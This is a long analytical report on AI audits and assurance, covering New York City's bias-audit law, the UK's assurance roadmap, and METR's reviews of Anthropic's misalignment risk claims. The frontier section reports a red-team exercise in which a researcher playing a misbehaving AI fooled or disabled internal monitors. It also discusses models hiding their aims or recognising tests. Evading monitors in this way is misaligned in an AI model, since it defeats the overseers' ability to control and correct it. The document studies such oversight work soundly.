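Timko and Schmidt give the fullest summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would probably gain customers from stricter enforcement. DCI's audits may also have been among those the state examined.

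The department relied mainly on complaints. State auditors tested this by calling the city's 311 line, which takes complaints from the public. Most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a blog post from a technology vendor, reports 12 test calls and two real complaints in two years. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants often can't tell that software has rejected them, and those who suspected it might have been sent to the wrong office.

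The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, according to the same blog post. The state auditors examined that review and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. One company may account for several of the 17.

All 32 companies came from the lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The state's count therefore leaves out employers that published no audit, where the more serious breaches may be. Still, it suggests that the city was missing faults in documents anyone could read. Gerchick and colleagues' work supports the state's finding, since they couldn't find the date of first use, which employers must publish, for 86 per cent of the audits.

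The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the software.

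However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a way to find breaches without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. As a result, nobody has established how many of the 17 were real. The main weakness also remains, because better handling of complaints does little about breaches that applicants can't see.

The department could probably do more under its existing powers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

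### Enforcement in 2026

In early 2026, soon after the Comptroller's report, Sam Levine became the department's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale, the department now has more money and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that use data. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

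In November 2026 WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them. This suggests that employers' lawyers expect more scrutiny, but it isn't evidence of more penalties under Local Law 144. The department's new analysts could start with the 17 potential violations and the employers whose 2023 audits were not followed by another. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software, which the department could check by asking them.

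## The UK's 2025 plan for third-party assurance

The UK government wanted a market for AI assurance without a general legal duty to buy it, unlike New York City, which created a market for bias audits by requiring employers to buy them. After the CDEI's 2021 roadmap, officials spent three years studying what held the industry back, and in September 2025 they published a plan for improving the firms that sell assurance. The CDEI had by then become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

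### What companies asked for in 2022

The CDEI began by asking companies about their difficulties. Its *Industry temperature check* drew on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews, and a survey of 41 people in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Each respondent chose the three most pressing barriers in their industry. A lack of knowledge and skills ranked high in all three industries. Recruitment and vehicle firms also reported little demand for assurance. Recruitment firms often bought their AI from suppliers and might assume the suppliers had already done the necessary checks.

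Many participants preferred outside assurers to their own staff because outsiders are impartial, but they doubted the quality of the services available. Providers might measure the same system differently, which made it hard to choose between them. Participants wanted someone to certify or accredit the assurers. The sample was too small to show how common each complaint was, but DSIT's larger study two years later found similar problems.

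Participants also wanted to see examples of good practice. CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) announced a portfolio of case studies, to be developed with the trade association techUK, and invited companies to submit their own. The portfolio appeared in 2023, and some of its case studies are now in the OECD's catalogue. Companies had good reason to submit their successes, so the portfolio is better evidence of which techniques they were using than of how well those techniques worked.

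### How the government counted 524 firms

In November 2024 DSIT published its first study of the AI assurance market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use up in producing it.

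The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the market estimates. Other contractors studied attitudes to assurance by surveying 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewing 30 more and holding focus groups with 35 members of the public. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics that ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and was probably for the market estimates. If so, the 2024 figure describes the market at the very start of that year or earlier.

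DSIT used a broad definition of an assurance firm:

| Type of firm | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which sell it among other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised firms, with assurance as part of their core offering | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Non-profits and universities don't count because they don't sell commercial services. The specialised firms, which are mostly small, contribute £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. The largest group is companies that build AI themselves, and the focus groups did not trust assurance provided only by a profit-seeking developer.

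The employment figures are also odd. According to DSIT, developers and specialised firms employ 96 per cent of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, an average of just over two each. The CDEI had expected established professional-services firms to do much of this work. Either those firms had hardly started, or the estimate omits many of their staff.

DSIT reported rapid growth in the number of specialised firms, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84. Some of that increase may come from a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector. The foreword to the UK government's 2025 roadmap gives the figure of 524 firms, but its introduction attributes an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" to the same 2024 study. The roadmap doesn't explain the smaller number, and no combination of the four types of firm adds up to 161.

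### How firm is the £18.8 billion?

There are two projections for 2035, based on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that the market could reach £6.53 billion if it keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remain. That would be growth of about 18 per cent a year from £1.01 billion in 2024.

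The 2025 roadmap replaced the earlier forecast with £18.8 billion, provided the UK removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. To reach that figure, the market would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. Neither the roadmap nor the ministerial statement that accompanied it, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), shows the calculation. The minister's foreword to the roadmap puts the market at "over" £18.8 billion, while the statement to Parliament puts it at "as much as" that.

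For comparison, the UK's AI sector contributed £11.8 billion in 2024, according to *Opportunities in the UK's fast growing AI market* (2025), a briefing from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) that cites British government figures. The UK's cyber security industry, the CDEI's preferred comparison in 2021, contributes £9.1 billion, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). On the higher projection of £18.8 billion, AI assurance would be worth about twice as much in 2035 as cyber security is now. That could happen if companies come to use AI for nearly everything, but the projection is a best case rather than a forecast.

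Even the lower projection extrapolates from a few years when the market was small and high percentage growth was easiest to achieve. DSIT's estimates of unmet demand, the gap between what suppliers earn and what customers might spend, are also very imprecise, ranging from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

### Four problems with supply

DSIT had promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 but published it on 3 September 2025. The UK government identifies four problems for third-party assurers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

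Customers have no reliable way to recognise good AI assurance. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and the existing certificates of competence came from organisations that the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, had not accredited. The government also cites the World Privacy Forum's finding that 38 per cent of AI governance tools were faulty, but that figure is a poor guide to what British firms sell.

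Good assurers are also hard to hire, because the work can require knowledge of machine learning, law, standards and the client's industry. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute studied the skills AI auditors need. Auditors who examine governance rely more on leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. All must be able to judge a system's effects on society. Firms mostly train their auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

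Assurers can struggle to get information because clients withhold training data and other secrets, or don't understand what the assurer needs and worry about revealing too much. Depending on the service, an assurer may need anything from a few documents to full white-box access. This range resembles University College London's seven-level scale, but the roadmap's main text doesn't mention the university, and by 2025 many other writers had drawn similar distinctions. The government considered secure environments in which assurers can examine a system without taking anything away, standards for transparency, and guidelines on what clients should share. It chose to start by mapping what each kind of assurer needs, which gives assurers no right to information that a client refuses to share.

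Outside firms see little of how developers build the most capable systems, so they struggle to invent tests for those systems. Investors also have little incentive to fund this research. An earlier government competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop bias audits.

All four problems concern supply, although DSIT's study had found that demand was also too low. Frontier Economics lists "positive externalities" among the causes, meaning that companies spend too little on audits that mostly protect other people, and better auditors won't solve that. The consultants recommended incentives for companies to use assurance, along with accreditation, research funding and consortiums. The roadmap includes research funding and a consortium and discusses accreditation, but it contains no incentives for companies to buy assurance.

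The trade association techUK describes other sources of demand in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026): investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. DSIT found in 2024 that customers were also looking to foreign rules, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring software.

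### People, methods or firms

To improve the quality of AI assurance, the government considered whether to support qualifications for the people who do the work, certification of their methods, or accreditation of their firms. The plan does not include certification of AI products.

| | Professionalisation | Process certification | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone checks | A person's skills, knowledge and conduct | A method, such as a bias audit | A firm's competence, impartiality and consistency |
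| Arguments for | Firms can show that their staff are qualified; newcomers get a recognised career | Customers know what they are buying, and different firms' results become more consistent; certificates based on global standards help firms sell abroad | Customers can look up accredited firms; it also rests on global standards |
| Arguments against | It needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist; the boundaries with data science and cyber security are unclear | It is slow and expensive, and may imply agreement on methods where there is none | Few suitable standards exist, and assurance firms do very different things |

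The UK government chose to start with professionalisation, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two approaches to work well. A method has to be settled before it can be certified. The government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has deterred many firms. An AI assurer that had paid for such a certificate might be reluctant to change its method when a better one appeared.

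BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The UK Cyber Security Council had set professional standards for cyber security that employers can use when hiring. The government thought a full regulator for the AI assurance profession would be premature, and suggested certifying AI auditors first because auditing is one of the more mature kinds of assurance.

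The case for process certification is stronger than this choice suggests. One auditor in New York based part of a bias audit on scores from a random-number function. A professional body could discipline such an auditor only after someone noticed and complained, and the auditor could leave a voluntary register and keep working. An accreditation body might find the fault when it reviewed the firm's files, if it picked that audit. A certified method could rule out random scores from the start. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, and uses an international standard to measure bias. If another firm held a certificate against that standard, customers would know that it measured bias in the same way.

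It is therefore easier to argue that professionalisation is the quickest place to start than that it best protects customers. In 2021, the CDEI favoured a different order and suggested accrediting particular certification schemes before whole firms.

### The consortium and the fund

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, DSIT convenes the consortium for an initial year and BCS leads it. Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. The other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith.

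techUK leads an advisory group for industry, which brings in companies that build, buy and assure AI. NPL, the national institute for the science of measurement, works on how to test AI systems. techUK names the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, as NPL's partner in the measurement and innovation work. The institute isn't among the consortium's founding members, and its own work is mostly on the frontier developers that the next section covers.

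BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year, which ends around June 2027:

- a framework of the skills and knowledge that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, covering behaviour, independence and accountability, and a process for registering the people who follow it
- a list of the information that each type of assurer needs
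- recommendations on data standards and on fitting British qualifications to foreign rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

The code matters most where auditors depend on their clients' fees, a problem that the CDEI neglected in 2021. It could, for example, forbid members to hide a client's restrictions on an audit, but a voluntary code binds only those who sign it. BCS also stands to gain from a register, since part of its income comes from membership and qualifications, and UKAS and BSI sell accreditation and certification. All three have relevant experience, but the Ada Lovelace Institute is the only member organisation whose main work is research on how AI affects the public.

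The government has committed most of the plan's money to measurement. In the roadmap, it promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026, DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract (before tax) with NPL for a new Centre for AI Measurement, running from April 2026 to March 2030. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 remains for other applicants.

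The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows that the department awarded the work without competition, on the grounds that no other supplier was technically able to do it. NPL is to create a centre for new testing tools, research ways to measure highly capable systems, and help companies validate their products. A shared laboratory could be good value, because small assurers can't afford such research alone. But the published performance targets are easy to meet. They include at least three research outputs and three events a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. None measures whether the tools work or whether anyone uses them.

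### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Accreditation has moved faster than the roadmap's caution might suggest, while the consortium works to develop the profession. It started narrowly, with the certification of companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. According to UKAS, the standard sets requirements for an AI management system, including leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. A management system here is a set of policies and procedures, not software.

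A company that sells hiring software might apply for a certificate. The certifier checks whether the company has made someone responsible for its AI, assesses risks, monitors its products and corrects problems. The company could find a ten-point gap between the selection rates for men and women, record it and decide that it is acceptable, all while following its own procedures perfectly, so the certificate wouldn't prove to a customer that the software is fair.

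The certificate is still useful, because a company with no procedures may never look for such a gap. It also covers matters that a test of one model can't, such as what happens when the next version comes out. It most resembles the ICO's governance audits of recruitment companies, although those auditors judged companies against the law.

Other standards apply to certifiers, because a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind. According to UKAS, a body accredited to it has shown that it is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. For example, India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation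 Review Report* (2026). The certifier states how its documents meet each requirement, including those from ISO/IEC 42006, and the board's assessors review the answers.

In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to the end of a pilot and 12 more in progress. It was observing their work in the UK, the United States, China and India. That November, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first to receive UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. At least three of the first seven have therefore finished the pilot.

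In August 2026, PECB (2026) became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. This partly fills the gap in qualifications that the government described a year earlier, without having to wait for the consortium's code. But PECB certifies auditors to audit procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, which is a different skill from testing a model for bias.

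### The forecast for 2026

The CDEI hoped in December 2021 for a thriving assurance industry within five years, and that period has now ended. An industry clearly exists. The association techUK writes in *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), its announcement for a conference on 2 December, that a UK AI assurance industry has emerged, as it had predicted. DSIT's figures support this and put the British market ahead of those in the United States, Germany and France relative to the size of each economy.

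It is harder to call the AI assurance industry mature. Its estimated value in 2024 was about a quarter of what cyber security had contributed in 2019, the figure the CDEI used as its model. In its 2021 roadmap, the UK government also cited the UK's data assurance industry, which then had 890 firms and 30,000 staff. DSIT later found fewer than half as many staff in AI assurance, even though it counted broadly.

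Of the CDEI's six priorities, standards have probably advanced most. The CDEI wanted an international standard for managing AI, and companies can now get an accredited certificate against one. The assurance profession has developed much more slowly. The CDEI asked professional and accreditation bodies for a joint plan in 2021, and in 2026 those bodies began working together on a code and a skills framework. In its June statement, techUK wrote that there was an appetite for assurance but not yet a profession that could deliver it credibly. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported a similar call from the deputy president of BCS in September.

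The shortage extends to areas where failures could be most serious. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors still limit the supply of assurance and the demand for it. On 30 November 2026, days before the CDEI's five years ended, techUK published *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), on how to build the trust, accountability and skills that essential services need before they can use AI safely.

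## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

An employer that buys hiring software wants to know whether one product works and treats applicants fairly. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also face the question of whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting against the people who run them.

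Auditors can measure bias by counting who gets selected, but they cannot measure the risk of catastrophe this way when no catastrophe has happened. Even if a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 tasks. A company that gives the model a million tasks a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may not be true if the model recognises that it is being tested.

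Auditors have to examine a company's internal monitoring and security as well as the model, because developers use their models to write code and run experiments, often before releasing them. Some developers now publish a long argument that the risk is acceptable, and an outside assessor judges whether the evidence supports it.

### Eight claims about misalignment

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cyber security specialists. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims.

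| What Anthropic considered | Its judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2. Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment that it has missed and that affects the model's behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| 4. Harm from severe misalignment that it has missed and that appears only in some situations | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
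| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
| 8. Risk from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned | Low |

Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", yet concludes that it is "very unlikely".

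That step is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are largely independent. If each would wrongly clear a misaligned model 30 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all four would clear it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). If one cause, such as a model that hides its aims well, defeats all four together, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Credit-rating agencies made this kind of mistake before 2008, when they treated mortgage defaults as more independent than they were. Anthropic does acknowledge, as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

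### Low risk, inadequate evidence

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assessed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models or inspecting the safeguards. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

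The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends mostly on something like the first claim in the table, which is the one most likely to stop being true. In a separate assessment that November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

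Jurkovic and colleagues still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have reached much the same conclusion whether the risk was low or high, its report can't rule out much, even if the conclusion is correct.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

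Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had tested some of that monitoring by working inside Anthropic and playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. That conclusion is reassuring only as long as models have to write down their plans where a monitor can read them.

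In May, METR had also reached a mixed conclusion about Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

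### The review as an assurance engagement

Accountancy's five elements of an assurance engagement show the strengths and weaknesses of the October review. Of the three parties, METR was the practitioner, Anthropic was the responsible party, and the users included governments, customers and anyone else a catastrophe might harm. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, so the users would have learned nothing if it had objected. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR made only minor changes, which did not affect its conclusions.

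The subject matter was much harder to measure than the lender's credit-scoring model. It covered several models and their safeguards, including Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic called only "Model 2". Some of these models and safeguards will have changed before METR published.

The criteria were the weakest element. No outside body has set a limit for an acceptable risk of catastrophe, so Anthropic chose the claims and the rating scale. Between its February and August reports, it also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for this, but a company that sets its own limits can move them as it approaches them. Two competent assessors could also read the same report and disagree about whether the risk is "low", which the accountancy rules for suitable criteria are meant to prevent.

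Nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic, the company under review. METR said so in its conclusion, where readers could see what it had examined and what Anthropic could have changed. An accountant following ISAE 3000 could not have written the same conclusion, because the standard requires a practitioner who can't get enough good evidence to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. METR instead gave its best guess and explained why the evidence did not establish it. This is more useful to readers than a refusal, but it is easy to misquote as an approval.

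### Who controls what assessors publish

Anthropic announced closer access for METR five days before the October review came out. In September 2026 it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

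In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements it had made in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of the internal risk report | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Agreed with each assessor |
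| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any part | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic could veto publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | Only if Anthropic didn't object | METR publishes its results | Assessors publish independently |

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR. A statement that "independent evaluators" have examined a company could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

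A deeper assessment of Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

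METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The work began two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Later redactions may therefore be narrower.

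Redaction removed nothing from the lightweight October review but most of the best evidence from the much deeper November one. This may be hard to avoid, because an assessor with more access sees more that the company wants to keep secret. Readers of the November assessment must rely more on METR's judgement, although METR had much better evidence for it.

That access also let METR challenge Anthropic on a point that outsiders without it could hardly have assessed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

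### How independent is METR?

Payment is less of a problem here than in most commercial audits. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. According to METR's *Updates*, it had also received commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

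The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom US regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR keeps its access only while it stays on good enough terms with Anthropic. If METR found something alarming, it could publish a warning but could not order Anthropic to stop.

The personal ties are a real conflict of interest, but METR's published criticism suggests that they haven't stopped it from embarrassing Anthropic. It is harder to judge what METR leaves out. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers METR's pilot assessment of four companies, discloses that METR sometimes withheld an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions,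 and offered companies a "silent exit option". METR stood by its conclusions, but a company that can leave quietly has a similar advantage to the New York employers who paid for bias audits and never published them.

An assessor with access and independence may still not be competent. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

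### Levels of assurance, and a law that requires audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits by the confidence they can provide. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose director, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The auditor would check the company's own claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with outside standards.

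On this scale, METR's October review would rank at or below the bottom, since METR took Anthropic's account of the evidence as given. The November assessment would probably rank higher because METR could question staff and analyse internal data. But a company that wanted to mislead six visitors could still prepare its employees or leave out a database. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the records were complete, such as comparing the company's reported training runs with its use of electricity and computer chips.

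The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives readers in its conclusions, not how dangerous a company is. A thorough audit might give readers great confidence that the risk is high, so a buyer comparing two developers would need to know both the level and the risk. The institute's proposed scope is wider than that of METR's October review, covering deliberate misuse, information security and harmful social effects as well as models that behave in unintended ways.

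Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law with such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The rest of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, which gives developers and auditors a year to prepare for the audits.

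A legal duty prevents a developer from cancelling its yearly audit after a bad result, as it could under a voluntary arrangement. New York's experience suggests that the other problems with voluntary arrangements remain. If Illinois developers choose and pay their auditors, as employers in New York do, they will have the same reason to prefer a lenient one. A required level of assurance would at least stop them from buying the least demanding audit available.

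### Are these audits premature?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing verification and auditing before the science can support them. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

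Cotra still wants outsiders involved, but she wants them to work more like scientists, proposing explanations and gathering new evidence instead of checking a company's argument line by line. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

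Cotra cites METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as coming fairly close. METR explained its methods in an appendix but didn't release its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard, since the public couldn't see most of the best evidence.

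Standards may never develop, however, if everyone waits for them before starting to audit. British companies had to issue audited statements from 1844, but British accountants did not issue their first formal accounting standard until the early 1970s. After its four-company pilot, METR concluded that future AI assessments needed clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its right to disclose redactions in the November assessment could be a starting point for such a standard.

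Supporters of compulsory inspection also argue that it is urgent. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy post, points out that the United States built an authority to inspect nuclear plants alongside the technology, and claims that it did so before any reactor melted down. But the same federal agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, and a reactor near Detroit had partly melted down in 1966. The example supports both early inspection and Gyges's demand for inspectors who are independent of the industry.

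The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of audit. METR noticed a miscounted survey answer and showed that a monitor could be fooled, neither of which required an agreed limit on catastrophic risk. In October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks. Auditors can already do this kind of work and check whether a company follows its published safety rules.

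From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could report which of a developer's factual claims were accurate, what the developer withheld and how easily its safeguards failed. To declare the developer safe, the auditor would also need better measurements of the total risk and a decision about how much risk the public should accept. A developer that pays for the audit should not make that decision.

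## What studies of auditors and audits have found

The audits described so far are individual cases, and people tend to write about the unusual ones. Some researchers have studied many audits by surveying auditors, interviewing them or collecting published work, and two followed one company's audit for a year. Their studies help show how typical the individual cases are.

### What happens to an auditor's advice

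Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, carried out the first broad survey of the field. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work, held ten interviews, and then sent a questionnaire to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 90 were in the United States and only 56 had taken part in an audit. Forty-three auditors reported what they needed and didn't have:

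| Unmet need | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| The power to require changes before launch | 53% |
| Reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| The ability to publish a report | 37% |
| Access to the people who built or ran the system | 23% |

More of the surveyed auditors lacked influence over the company than lacked access to its system or staff. Four in five had recommended changes that nobody made, but companies may still have followed most of the advice. If each auditor had made 20 recommendations and clients had refused 8 per cent of them at random, about 81 per cent of auditors would have had at least one refused. The survey is therefore compatible with the ICO's recruitment audits, in which companies fully accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations. Companies may also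 find it easier to refuse a consultant than a regulator.

Access depended on the auditor's position. None of the auditors employed by the company itself lacked the data or technical access they needed, while 58 per cent of hired auditors and half of the unhired outsiders did. Each group had at most 16 people, so these percentages are rough. (The survey calls hired auditors "second-party", a term that ISO and IEC use for assessment by customers.)

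Most respondents (82 per cent) thought the law should require companies to disclose at least the main results of audits. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven shared some documentation and only four shared results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing.

The auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field, including Raji and Buolamwini themselves, had all published at least one audit. This suggests that publishing audits doesn't damage an auditor's reputation, though respondents were unlikely to name auditors whose work they had never seen.

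### Which audits changed something

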